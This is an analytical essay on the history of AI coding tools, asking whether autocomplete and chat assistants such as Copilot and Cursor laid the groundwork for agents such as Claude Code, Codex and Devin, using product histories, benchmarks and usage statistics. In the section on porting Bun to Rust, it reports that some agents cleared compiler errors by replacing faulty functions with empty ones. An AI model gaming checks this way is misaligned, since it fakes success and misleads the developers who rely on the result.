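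Lau and Guo warn that agents working at the same time may make edits that overlap or conflict. Autocomplete did not have this problem. Cursor lets agents work in separate "worktrees", parallel working copies of one repository.

Truell and Asif kept much of the editor. Developers can still open files, jump to a function's definition, and inspect and edit changes before merging them. Early testers of the new version told the company they liked this combination. Users can also switch back to the old editor. Real Python, a site for Python programmers, notes that Cursor can still import VS Code settings and run most VS Code extensions.

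Some users disliked the change. InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model* quotes one who stayed with Cursor "because it's so good at being an IDE", and another who found that supervising agents made it almost impossible to concentrate. These are only a few forum comments, so we can't tell how common such views were, but some people in 2026 had ready access to agents and still preferred to work mainly in the code.

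### Ninety tools in three periods

The histories of Copilot and Cursor could be unrepresentative, since the two companies watched each other closely. Lau and Guo compared the features of 90 systems, sometimes by trying the tools themselves. They searched the proceedings of 11 research conferences for academic prototypes, and company websites, documentation, videos and forums for commercial products. A product could count more than once if an update substantially changed how it worked.

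The three periods (autocomplete, chat and agents) overlap. Truell also divides the history into three periods, but his are Tab, synchronous agents and cloud agents. He leaves out chat, although Cursor had it. The boundaries depend on which features the person drawing them considers important.

Commercial products became more alike over the period, and from 2024 many added agents that could query a model repeatedly and use outside tools. Lau and Guo suggest that the products converged because companies were hearing similar things from users and copying each other. Better models could be another reason, but Lau and Guo deliberately ignored differences between models because they were studying interfaces. Their study therefore shows the order in which interfaces appeared, and can't separate the effect of earlier products from that of better models.

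The timing of academic projects is weak evidence for the model-driven hypothesis over the idea that researchers were copying commercial agents. Lau and Guo found 15 academic papers from the first months of 2025, including two, DynEx and Dream Garden, that were moving towards autonomous agents. They assume that a prototype takes 18 to 24 months to build, test and publish. If so, work on these projects began in 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were already available but neither Copilot nor Cursor had an agent mode.

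### Installed users and company approvals

The evidence for the foundation hypothesis is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

Copilot's agent mode clearly benefited from Copilot's existing users. They found it in a menu they already had, and their paid plans included it. Companies could turn on the February 2025 release for a whole organisation at once, according to DEVOPSdigest's *GitHub Copilot introduces agent mode and next edit suggestions*. An unknown company selling the same agent would have had to find these customers and persuade them to install something new.

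At first, developers had to approve every terminal command before the agent could run it, and Nikolic still listed automatic approval of some commands as future work. By early 2026 GitHub offered a sandbox, which restricts what commands can reach, and "hooks", which let a customer's own code block a command before it runs. A company that had approved Copilot in 2022 therefore had to make a new decision about whether to let it run commands.

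Cursor drew much of its audience from VS Code, which had about 50 million active users in 2024. New customers could bring their settings and extensions with them, and the layout was familiar. These advantages came from the editor itself, so a company could have forked VS Code and sold an agent in it without ever offering autocomplete.

Company approvals may also have slowed the adoption of new agents. Lekhi and Nguyen note that Cursor's early customers were mostly individuals and small teams, while larger teams may already have been committed to Copilot because Microsoft sold it with other products. If so, a company's contract for an assistant could have made it slower to try another vendor's agent. Even so, half of the Fortune 500 were Cursor customers by June 2025, although a few developers in one department may be enough to make a large company a customer.

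Codeium gained a more general advantage. It announced a SOC 2 report in August 2023, 15 months before it released its own editor, Windsurf, according to its old posts, which Cognition now hosts. SOC 2 is an independent audit of how a company protects data, and corporate buyers often ask for one. Having the report early probably only saved Codeium some time, because a startup with no earlier product can also pay for an audit.

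### Code search and context

Lau and Guo describe how the small prompts of the first completion tools grew to include whole files, summaries of a project's structure and records of what the developer had recently edited or run. Agents need the same kinds of information, and Cursor's agents use some of the same technology.

Cursor's search system first identifies which files have changed. It calculates a short fingerprint for each file and combines these into fingerprints for larger groups of files, up to one for the whole project, in a structure called a Merkle tree. If one file changes, only its own fingerprint and those of the groups containing it change, so the software can find that file quickly and upload only that file.

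Cursor then divides the files into segments and converts each into a list of numbers called an embedding. Segments with similar meanings should have similar numbers. When a developer asks a question, Cursor converts it into an embedding too and retrieves the closest segments. A question about who can sign in could lead to auth.ts even if the words "sign in" never appear there.

Lekhi and Nguyen report that Cursor's agent mode finds relevant parts of a project with code search and Cursor's own retrieval models. This is direct reuse, since codebase search is also useful in chat. Copilot had ways to collect context before agent mode, but Nikolic puts more emphasis on what was new. The first prompt in Copilot's agent mode contains the user's request, a summary of the project's structure, details of the computer and descriptions of the available tools.

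Nikolic's team spent much of its development time rewriting the tool descriptions and standing instructions, then watching how the models behaved. The description for reading a file, for example, requires the model to specify a range of lines and states that a larger file will come back with an outline of the rest. The model can then make another request. This work was specific to agents, since nobody writes such instructions for a developer who opens a file herself.

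Cursor's existing index probably made its agent faster and better at vague questions, but it probably wasn't essential, since an agent can also fetch files itself, as in the login-bug session.

### Applying edits

Reuse is clearest in how the tools change files. A large model may be good at deciding on an edit but slow at rewriting a 500-line file to include it. Copilot Edits therefore uses one model to propose edits and a second, faster one to apply them to the file. The second model uses speculative decoding, which guesses several pieces of text in advance and checks them together. This works well when most of the file stays the same.

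Agent mode uses this system as one of its tools. Cursor works similarly, with the agent generating changes and a specialised model called Apply merging them into the files. In both products the developer can inspect the changes and accept or undo them. An agent without such a system could still have edited files in a simpler way, such as by replacing one exact passage with another.

But GitHub's version of this foundation was recent. GitHub announced Copilot Edits only four months before agent mode, and made it generally available on the day the agent preview appeared. Chat could change documents from 2023, but the 2021 and 2022 versions of Copilot inserted text at the cursor and did not need to coordinate edits across files. So agent mode built more on the end of the assistant phase than on the years of autocomplete.

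### Project instruction files

Developers can give an assistant a text file of standing instructions about a project, such as its preferred coding style or the version of a library it uses. GitHub calls these custom instructions. GitHub (2025) announced their general release alongside improvements to agent mode. Agent mode follows them too, and the planned background agent was supposed to as well. Cursor calls its equivalent "rules", and its command-line agent also uses them.

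A team that had written such a file for chat could therefore use it with an agent on the first day. But some of the advice in these files was of little use. The software consultancy Scott Logic quotes a public set of Cursor rules that included the instruction to "always write correct, up to date, bug free" code. An agent benefits more from instructions about actions, such as which command runs the tests and which folders it must not change, and the team would probably have to add those.

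These files also give a vendor little protection against competitors, because they are plain text and a developer can copy them to a different tool in a minute. Lau and Guo found that Claude Code, a command-line agent, supports project rules as well. Writing instructions may have helped agents generally, but it gave no lasting advantage to the vendor that first encouraged it.

### Usage data

GitHub's *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle* (2023) analysed 934,533 Copilot users and found that they accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average during Copilot's first year on the market, and that the rate rose as they gained experience. By January 2025, Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, was producing more than a billion characters of edits a day.

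There is little evidence that the agents were trained on records of accepted suggestions. Copilot's agent mode first used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and later also from Google, all of which customers could use elsewhere. Nikolic describes automated tests and repeated changes to the prompts, but no training on such records. Lekhi and Nguyen give better training data as one reason Tab improved, but Tab is still an autocomplete product.

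Cursor already had an agent when it released Composer. Agent mode had arrived months earlier using other companies' models, so neither Copilot nor Cursor needed an agent model trained on its own assistant's data to get started. Lekhi and Nguyen's profile includes a chart of Composer's ability improving with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Some of those scores could come from users' reactions, but they could also come from automated tests.

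### Engineering teams and money

The people who built the assistants often built the agents too. Thomas Dohmke, GitHub's chief executive from 2021 to 2025, announced Copilot's general release, chat and agent mode. Truell and Asif had worked on Cursor since its founding. The VS Code team tested agent mode in its daily work across more than 200 repositories it maintained and quickly learned what was failing, as any software company can by using its own product.

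Assistants also brought in money. Sequoia Capital's *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot* reports that Copilot accounted for more than 40% of GitHub's revenue growth. This revenue made it easier to justify a large team and further investment in AI tools. Cursor started with only $400,000 from investors in 2022, which was hardly enough to train its own models.

Agents did not necessarily depend on income from Copilot subscriptions. Microsoft could have paid for agent mode without it, and investors were willing to finance agents directly. Cognition, the company behind Devin, reached a valuation of $2 billion with a product that took on whole tasks from the beginning. Copilot may have made investors more confident by showing that developers would pay for AI, but that is weaker support than funding the work.

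### "Then the models improved"

This reuse is compatible with the model-driven hypothesis, since the reused parts may have been convenient without being necessary. The order of releases doesn't settle the matter either, because autocomplete would have come first whether it helped make agents possible or was simply the easiest thing to do with a weak model.

Truell mainly credits better models for the move to agents. After describing Tab's success, he writes, "Then the models improved." Agents could handle more context, use more tools and carry out longer sequences of actions. Developers' habits began to change slowly in the summer of 2025, then changed quickly over the following months. He doesn't credit Tab with teaching people to use agents, although that would have flattered his company, which made Tab.

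His timing is less precise than it looks. He associates the rapid change "over the last few months" with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex 5.3 and Cursor's Composer 1.5. The first two came out in February 2026, the month he was writing, so they can explain only the end of that period. Earlier models, better harnesses or word of mouth may have started the change. Cursor also funded Composer 1.5 through a business that had grown up around an assistant.

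GitHub's accounts also suggest that better models improved agent mode. Nikolic reported that agent mode worked significantly better in early tests with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that his team preferred the Claude Sonnet models to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Changing the model made a noticeable difference even though the editor and tools stayed largely the same. When GitHub rolled agent mode out more widely, it said it expected further progress as reasoning models improved. These statements describe how well agents worked, so they support the model-driven hypothesis only if people were mainly waiting for agents that worked better.

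In November 2023, GitHub already had many users, corporate customers, a chat panel and a prototype, Copilot Workspace, that could plan a change, test it and try to fix errors. Agent mode still took another 15 months to reach preview, so customers and distribution were evidently not enough. Over those months the available models improved, but GitHub also developed Copilot Edits. The delay could therefore have been because the models weren't yet capable enough or because GitHub hadn't yet built the necessary software.

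Comparing companies is somewhat more informative. Copilot's preview began 21 months before Cursor launched, and Copilot had far more users. If agents had mainly required a large base of people accustomed to assistants, Copilot should have had a clear lead. Instead, both products had agent modes by early 2025, and Codeium had released Windsurf only a few months before. Companies with very different histories reached agents at about the same time, when all of them had access to similar models. They could also have been copying each other, since a company can copy interface features much faster than it can build a large user base.

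Customers may also have been slow to adopt agents. Scott Logic's April 2025 overview of the tools ends with its author choosing an assistant inside the editor over a more autonomous product because he wanted to be in control "for now". He had tried Copilot Workspace and liked it. His main reservation about agents was that AI was still unreliable, a problem better models could fix. But he was also happy with the assistant he had, and without it he might have tolerated more errors from an agent.

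## The record outside code editors: command-line and background agents

Copilot and Cursor both offered autocomplete before they added agents. Devin, Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex skipped that stage, so their history is better evidence of whether agents needed it.

### Early loops and SWE-bench

Programmers were already running language models in loops by the spring of 2023. The best-known example was Auto-GPT, a free program released that March that used GPT-4. It attracted huge interest but often repeated itself or lost track of the goal. Aider, a command-line tool released a few months later, was less ambitious but more useful. Developers chatted with a model, and Aider edited their files and recorded each change as a commit they could undo.

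In October 2023, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced a benchmark for such systems, *SWE-bench*. They collected 2,294 issues that developers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to write a change that passes the project's tests. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the issues. But the models couldn't explore the code or run anything. They received files picked by a search program and had to write the whole change in one attempt.

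In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez and colleagues put the model in a loop with simple commands for searching, reading and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.5% of the issues this way, compared with 1.3% in one attempt. The harness increased the success rate almost tenfold without a change of model, though the agent still failed on seven out of eight issues.

Better models produced the next gains. In October 2024 Anthropic ran several of its models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench issues that people had checked. All used the same simple harness, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Claude 3 Opus, from March, resolved 22%. The first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June, resolved 33%, and a new version resolved 49%. The issues came from public projects whose code the models may have seen in training, so developers probably got worse results on their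 own work.

In the invented example earlier, a good chat assistant raised the success rate an agent needed from 25% to 37.5%. Anthropic's models passed both rates on this test within about seven months. If agents improved nearly as fast on ordinary work, a good assistant would have delayed a developer's switch by months rather than years.

### Devin

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024 and called it the first "AI software engineer". The company claimed Devin could browse the web, write and run code, and debug it over long sessions. It reported that Devin had resolved 13.9% of a sample of SWE-bench issues. University researchers published a similar score for SWE-agent a few weeks later, and neither they nor Cognition had an assistant product to build on.

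Vaughan (2026), who writes about Codex, recalls that Cognition's announcement of Devin got enormous attention. Independent evaluations then found large gaps between the company's demonstrations and Devin's performance on standard benchmarks.

Devin appeared in the middle of the assistant phase, when Copilot was already popular, yet plenty of people were curious about an agent. Many of them may never have considered paying for one, but Devin's launch should have been much quieter if assistants had satisfied developers so well that they ignored agents.

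### How Claude Code began

Claude Code started as an experiment by Boris Cherny, who joined Anthropic in September 2024 and wanted to learn to use its API, the service through which other programs use Claude. He built a small program for the terminal so he wouldn't have to design an interface, he explains in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. When he asked what music he was listening to, Claude wrote code to query his music player, using a language he didn't know. According to Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview with Cherny and the product manager Cat Wu, the tool suddenly became useful once he let it run commands and write code.

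A fifth of Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code on the first day of its internal release. Cherny recalls in Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, asked him whether he was forcing them to use it. In February 2025 the company released it to the public as a "limited research preview", in the same announcement as a new model (Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*).

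Anthropic's engineers were not typical customers, because they worked for the company that made the model and could use the tool as much as they liked for free. Their enthusiasm shows that the tool was useful to some programmers in late 2024, but not that ordinary companies would have bought it then.

Cherny gives two explanations for the lack of such a product in 2024 that are hard to reconcile. He says coding products all worked inside editors because the models of the time could only manage "fancy autocomplete". He also says there was a "product overhang", meaning the model could already do things that no product let it do. The second explanation seems closer to the truth, because the model he had in mind, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was the one available when his colleagues started using the prototype every day.

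An overhang is a problem for a strict version of the model-driven hypothesis, because it means the model was good enough for agents before anyone built them. Companies that were busy improving their editors may have been slow to build agents, in which case work on assistants delayed agents regardless of what customers wanted. The delay looks short, though. Anthropic released Claude Code eight months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024.

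Cherny's team was also building for later models. He told Latent Space that a company wanting broad appeal immediately would build something like Cursor or Windsurf, both of which he used. Anthropic wanted something that might become a big product a year later, as the model improved. So even the people building Claude Code thought most developers in early 2025 were better served by an AI editor. They expected better models to change this, and don't seem to have thought developers needed more practice with assistants first.

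The team soon added a setting that accepts edits automatically. Cat Wu said users had asked for it because they had come to trust Claude Code and wanted to leave it working on its own. This resembles the gradual route from tool to agent that Karnofsky described, but these users gained their trust by supervising an agent. Years of using autocomplete may also have helped, but Wu didn't mention that.

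### Codex, Copilot's background agent and Jules

OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source terminal agent, on 16 April 2025. Vaughan notes that the company presented it as a developer tool, without the fanfare of a major launch. A month later OpenAI added a cloud agent, also called Codex, to ChatGPT. Subscribers could give it several tasks to do in parallel, such as writing features and fixing bugs, according to *Your Robot Dev Team*. The agent worked on its own for up to 30 minutes and returned a pull request (Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*).

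Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, told LinearB that his team is "first and foremost" building an agent, and a fairly general one. Codex's cloud agent went from first line of code to public launch in seven weeks, Gizmodo reported, drawing on an account by Calvin French-Owen, who had worked on it at OpenAI. That is little time to build elaborate software around a model, so most of what made Codex work must have existed already, in the model, in OpenAI's cloud systems or in ordinary programming tools.

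GitHub announced its background agent on 19 May 2025. The next day, Google opened a public test of Jules, a similar agent that works on a copy of the project in Google's cloud. The two companies had very different histories with coding assistants, as the table shows.

| Agent | Announcement or release | Where it first ran | Maker's earlier AI products for programmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | March 2024 | Cloud | None |
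| Claude Code | February 2025 | Terminal | Claude chat; models for editor companies |
| Codex CLI | April 2025 | Terminal | ChatGPT; the model behind the first Copilot |
| Codex in ChatGPT | May 2025 | Cloud | The same, plus Codex CLI |
| Copilot coding agent | May 2025 | Cloud | Copilot completion, chat and agent mode |
| Jules | May 2025 | Cloud | Gemini Code Assist, an editor assistant |

Codex in ChatGPT, Copilot's agent and Jules all arrived within five days. GitHub had been selling an assistant for almost three years but had no visible head start in background agents. This supports the model-driven hypothesis, but the timing is partly coincidental, since Microsoft and Google held their annual developer conferences that week. Each company could also see roughly what the others were doing.

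Google gave Jules a command-line version in October 2025. By late November 2026, the command-line version of Codex could hand tasks to the cloud and used GPT-6.2 Sol by default, according to Crosley, who maintains a long guide to it. GitHub now calls its background agent Copilot cloud agent. Claude Code can run many copies of its model at once through "dynamic workflows", which the Bun project described below used heavily.

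### What these agents needed

A terminal gives a coding agent nearly every tool a programmer has, including search, compilers, test commands and the project's own scripts. Cherny calls Claude Code a Unix utility, after the small command-line programs that people combine to do larger jobs. For example, a developer with a thousand minor style errors could start a thousand copies of Claude Code and have each one fix one error and open a pull request.

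Version control lets the developer undo the agent's mistakes. The usual system, Git, dates from 2005. A background agent also needs a way to submit its work, which pull requests already provided. GitHub runs its background agent on GitHub Actions, a service many projects already used to run their tests.

Agents use tests to check whether their changes worked, and tests can also help train the model. The first model in the Codex cloud agent was codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The AI Engineer's *How OpenAI Codex Works* explains that OpenAI further trained codex-1 by reinforcement learning on real software tasks, rewarding it when the test suite passed. The Codex team told Sequoia Capital that they had to go beyond competitive programming, whose puzzles are short and self-contained, to match what software engineers need.

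This kind of training requires projects with working tests rather than the records of accepted suggestions that assistants could collect. OpenAI may have used those records too, but the main training signal came from running code.

The model is the part of Codex most likely to have benefited from assistants, mainly through revenue. Customers of ChatGPT, which is a chat assistant in the sense used here, helped pay for the research behind o3, and some of them used ChatGPT for programming. This gives the foundation hypothesis some support in the case of Codex. A contribution from autocomplete is much harder to find. OpenAI had trained the model behind the first Copilot, but codex-1 came from o3, a general reasoning model that appeared four years later.

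Claude Code borrowed a few smaller things. A Latent Space interviewer compared its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, to Cursor's rules. Cherny said his team had considered many complicated ways to give the agent a memory, partly inspired by other companies' products, and then chose the simplest, a text file. The team could easily have come up with that without Cursor.

### Entrants without an autocomplete product

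Claude Code is the best single case for the model-driven hypothesis. Anthropic had no autocomplete product and no editor, and the original team was three people. A Platformer column calls Claude Code the fastest-growing AI coding tool in the world by most measures, though the columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

By January 2026, major engineering teams across Microsoft had widely adopted Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so its engineers already had an assistant, an editor and an agent from their own employer. If companies that sold assistants had a decisive advantage in selling agents, Microsoft should have been one of the hardest places for another company to win users.

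Adoption also didn't depend on companies having approved earlier tools. Cherny had expected to sell Claude Code to large companies from the top down. Instead, engineers tried it in the evening or at the weekend and brought it to work if they liked it, and their employers adopted it later (Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026)). He says even the largest companies followed this pattern. A company that already had a Copilot contract may still have approved agents faster, but Cherny's account suggests many developers didn't wait for permission.

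He also says that each new model improved the tool and brought in more users, as the model-driven hypothesis predicts. But his company sells the models, so he would naturally notice their effect more than the effects of other things.

Cognition's first product was an agent, Devin, which launched in early 2024 with a lot of publicity but was unreliable. Claude Code launched 11 months later with far less publicity and spread quickly. Models had improved a great deal in between, though the two products also differed in price and design.

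### Were the first users already assistant users?

Supporters of the foundation hypothesis can reply that these companies sold to people who were already used to working with AI assistants. Microsoft's engineers already had experience with AI help. Cherny said that Anthropic used all the rival tools in-house, and one of his interviewers reported using Cursor every day. On this view, Anthropic didn't need its own autocomplete product because GitHub and Cursor had spent years introducing programmers to AI at their own expense.

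This is plausible, but the evidence for it is a handful of anecdotes. There seems to be no public count of which tools Claude Code's or Codex's first customers had used before. Such a count would also be of limited use, because by 2025 most programmers who were keen to try new tools had probably already used Copilot or ChatGPT. A fairer comparison would be with equally keen developers who had never used an assistant, but the builders' accounts don't include the information needed to make it.

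There is better evidence that model makers supplied the assistant companies. Maginative's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* reported that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Cursor called Claude "best-in-class for real-world coding tasks" and Cognition also praised it. Copilot's agent mode used Anthropic's models too. So assistants brought Anthropic revenue before it had its own coding product, and some of that money presumably went into better models.

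Cherny told Platformer that Anthropic wanted its own coding product because it would help the company build better coding models and study safety. This suggests that sales to companies like Cursor had not taught Anthropic all it wanted to know about programmers. Those sales probably benefited Anthropic more financially than technically.

The interviews also contain a little evidence for the substitution hypothesis. One of the Latent Space interviewers described the advice to try fast, cheap tools first and move up to Claude Code only after those have failed. At the time, Claude Code cost an average of about $6 a day per active user, far more over a month than a basic Cursor subscription. A developer who followed this advice would use an agent less because she had an assistant, but she would still turn to the agent for work the assistant couldn't do.

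### Cognition buys an editor

*Autonomous coding agents* groups Cursor's background agents with Codex, Jules and Devin, and puts Claude Code with Copilot and Windsurf among the agents that developers supervise. Editor companies had moved into background work, and companies that started with agents were soon moving into editors.

OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, the editor from the autocomplete company Codeium. After the bid lapsed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and key researchers and licensed its technology in a $2.4 billion deal that excluded most of the 250 staff, eCommerceNews reported. On 14 July 2025, Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company.

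In *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf*, Wu (2025) told his staff that Cognition was acquiring a company with $82 million in annual recurring revenue, more than 350 corporate customers and hundreds of thousands of daily users. He wrote that combining Devin's rapid adoption with Windsurf's editor and sales organisation would be "a massive unlock". Cognition had set out to sell an agent without an assistant, but after 16 months it evidently thought an assistant company's customers were worth buying.

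This is good evidence for the part of the foundation hypothesis about customers, but it's hard to say how much the assistant phase contributed. Windsurf had included its own agent, Cascade, for months before the sale, so some of the revenue came from people who were already paying for an agent. Codeium's earlier work as an autocomplete company may have won many of the corporate contracts, but Wu's figures don't separate that contribution from the agent's.

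Wu also emphasised that Windsurf now had "full" access to the latest Claude models. A month earlier, Windsurf had revealed that Anthropic had significantly reduced its supply of them, according to The American Bazaar. An editor with hundreds of thousands of users could therefore lose much of its appeal if one model maker stopped supplying it. Anthropic depended less on Windsurf, because it had other customers and, by then, its own agent.

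In June 2026 Cognition changed Windsurf's name to Devin Desktop. The main screen is now a board for managing agents on the developer's machine and in the cloud. Existing users received the change as an ordinary update, with the same plans and prices (Cognition, *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop*, 2026). Cognition kept the full editor, and existing extensions and keyboard shortcuts still work. It replaced Cascade with a new local agent, rewritten from scratch, and gave users until 1 July to switch.

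So the editor and its users proved more durable than the agent inside it. *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering* (Wu and Wang, 2026) gives the company's explanation, which is that engineers increasingly manage agents but sometimes still need to inspect the code and make the final edit themselves. Devin Desktop also runs rival agents, including Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent. *Cognition Aims to Be the Switzerland of AI Agents with App Makeover* (Drew) describes this as a bet on being a neutral platform. Running rival agents also suggests that Cognition doesn't expect owning the editor to be enough to make its users choose Devin.

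### Porting Bun to Rust

Agents can now take on much larger jobs than the login bug. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes a five-month experiment at OpenAI in which Codex wrote every line of an internal product, including its tests. He estimates that this took a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. Because Codex also wrote the tests, they are a weaker check than tests people had written beforehand.

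A project at Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had a stronger check. Claude Code runs on Bun. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains how he used Claude Code to translate it into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

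He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults without seeing its reasoning, and another applied the corrections. At peak, about 64 copies worked at once.

Two minutes into the full run, the agents were disrupting one another's work with Git commands, so Sumner had Claude change the instructions to forbid those commands. Once the agents had translated every file, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, so he added a rule against that too. The agents then worked through Bun's existing test suite, which makes over a million checks. Two days after the first full run on Bun's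 test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

Sumner merged the new version after 11 days, when every test passed on all six platforms. The translation cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. His team later found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. In one, Rust, unlike Zig, dropped an instruction from the released version, so a feature that worked during testing failed for users. Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it runs on the new version.

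Bun was an unusually suitable project because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could check most of that behavior. Cherny told Platformer that coding is "solved" only for the fairly simple projects he works on, and that models still make mistakes in the large, complicated ones that many companies have.

Sumner says that without agents his team would never have attempted the rewrite and would have kept fixing the bugs one at a time. Autocomplete and chat were available throughout Bun's recent history but had not made a year-long rewrite worthwhile. A good assistant could hardly have reduced the demand for an agent on a job like this, because it did too little of the work to replace one.

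## Usage counts from vendors and public repositories

The Bun rewrite was a single project, led by an employee of the company that makes the agent. Broader evidence of how many developers moved to agents, and when, comes from vendors, who count their users, and from researchers, who count the traces that agents leave in public repositories.

### Cursor's reversed ratio

Cursor's usage counts are useful for comparing autocomplete with agents because its customers have both in one editor. Truell reports that in March 2025 Cursor had about 2.5 users of Tab, its autocomplete feature, for every agent user. By late February 2026 it had two agent users for every Tab user, and agent usage had grown more than 15-fold in a year. He writes that most Cursor users now "never touch the tab key".

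A mass conversion from autocomplete to agents is one of several changes that could have produced these ratios. Suppose Cursor had 250 Tab users and 100 agent users in March 2025. The table shows three ways it could then have reached two agent users for every Tab user.

| Growth in agent users | Agent users in 2026 | Tab users in 2026 | Change in Tab users | Growth in usage per agent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
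| 3-fold | 300 | 150 | −100 | 5-fold |
| 5-fold | 500 | 250 | None | 3-fold |
| 10-fold | 1,000 | 500 | +250 | 1.5-fold |

If agent users grew threefold, at least 100 people stopped using Tab because they switched to agents or left Cursor. If agent users grew tenfold, Tab gained 250 users and may not have lost any. Even if the number of Tab users stayed at 250, they could be the same 250 people or 250 different ones.

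The 15-fold growth in usage doesn't show which row is correct, because Truell doesn't define usage. If he means the total amount of work that agents did, every row is possible. The last column shows how much more each user would have had to do with agents.

The ratios limit what the shares could be, whichever row is closest. Among people who used Tab, agents or both in March 2025, at most 40% used agents (100 of 250, if every agent user also used Tab). By February 2026, at least 67% did (if nobody used both). Over the same 11 months, the share using Tab fell from at least 71% to at most 50%. Truell's remark about the tab key therefore adds little to the ratio.

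Agents clearly displaced autocomplete as the tool most Cursor users relied on. It is much harder to tell whether autocomplete had delayed agents. In the tenfold case, all 250 original Tab users could have kept ignoring agents while newcomers adopted them, as the substitution hypothesis predicts. In the threefold case, 100 Tab users could have moved to agents inside a product they already had, which fits the foundation hypothesis better.

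Cursor could narrow this down by following individual accounts. It could check whether people who used only Tab in March 2025 were using Tab, agents, both or neither a year later. For people who used agents in 2026, it could check when they joined and what they used first. The most useful comparison would be between heavy and light Tab users who joined at the same time. If heavy users took longer to try agents, that would support the substitution hypothesis, although heavy users might also be keener to try new features. Cursor's records would still not cover any years that new customers had previously spent using Copilot.

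Truell also reports that background agents made 35% of the pull requests Cursor merged internally. He says the developers who work this way run several agents at once and have them write almost all their code. Cursor's developers build agents for a living, so they probably use them much more than Cursor's customers do. A one-line fix also counts as much as a new feature in this figure, and the other 65% of pull requests may contain plenty of code from synchronous agents.

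### Heavy and light users

Someone who tries an agent once a week and someone who runs ten all day each count as one user in a count of agent users. Cursor's later figures show how much this difference in use matters.

*The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, summarises Cursor's spring 2026 report on developers' habits. The median user generated about 700 lines of code a week with Cursor, the user at the 90th percentile about 9,000, and the top 1% generated 30,000 to 40,000.

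The report also recorded a jump in the share of developers who let agents commit changes without a manual step, from 10% to around 40% in about a month. Gergely points out that this coincided with the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These developers were presumably using agents already, and Cursor had not become a different kind of product. The jump is therefore fairly good evidence that better models lead people to hand over more work, though a change to Cursor's settings could have had a similar effect. Gergely takes it to mean that these developers no longer check the code themselves, but some may read it later, in the pull request.

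By November 2026, Cursor was reporting that AI edits per developer had nearly tripled since the first week of January and the size of the median pull request had more than doubled. Over four weeks, the top 10% of users consumed nearly two-thirds of all tokens. In the most engaged group, 86.6% of users had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile. Most of the second group apparently still worked with one agent at a time.

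Some of the gap between groups comes from how Cursor defines them. In June, 81% of its "power users" used subagents (agents launched by another agent to handle part of a task), compared with 15% of users in the middle band. Cursor sorted people by how many tokens they used in the agent panel, and subagents use tokens, so people who relied on subagents were more likely to end up in the top group.

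Cursor's figures for background agents suggest that many of them are less independent than the name implies. In June 2026, about a third of conversations with a single developer message led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those. With 12 or more messages, more than four-fifths led to a pull request, and developers merged 59%. So about 22% of single-message conversations ended in merged code, compared with at least 47% of the longest ones. Developers may keep talking to an agent because it is doing well, but a lot of the successful work still came from sessions in which they returned repeatedly to give instructions.

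### Counts from OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub

Codex had more than 5 million weekly users by the start of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). That was more than six times as many as in February, when the company launched a desktop app. About 20% of the June users were knowledge workers who mostly used Codex for things like reports, spreadsheets and presentations. If all the others were developers, about 4 million developers used Codex each week.

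Codex had at most about 830,000 users of any kind in February, so the number of developers using it had grown at least nearly fivefold in four months. Few of the new developers can have been new to AI. OpenAI doesn't say how many came from ChatGPT, Copilot or a rival agent, and each route would have different implications for the three hypotheses.

The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) reports that Codex had only about 600,000 weekly users at the beginning of the year. It attributes the slow start to a late launch, poor support for Windows and models that developers considered weaker than Claude on large projects. ChatGPT's large user base had not been enough to make Codex a success. Growth sped up after February, when OpenAI released both the desktop app and a better model, GPT-5.3 Codex, either of which could have been the main cause.

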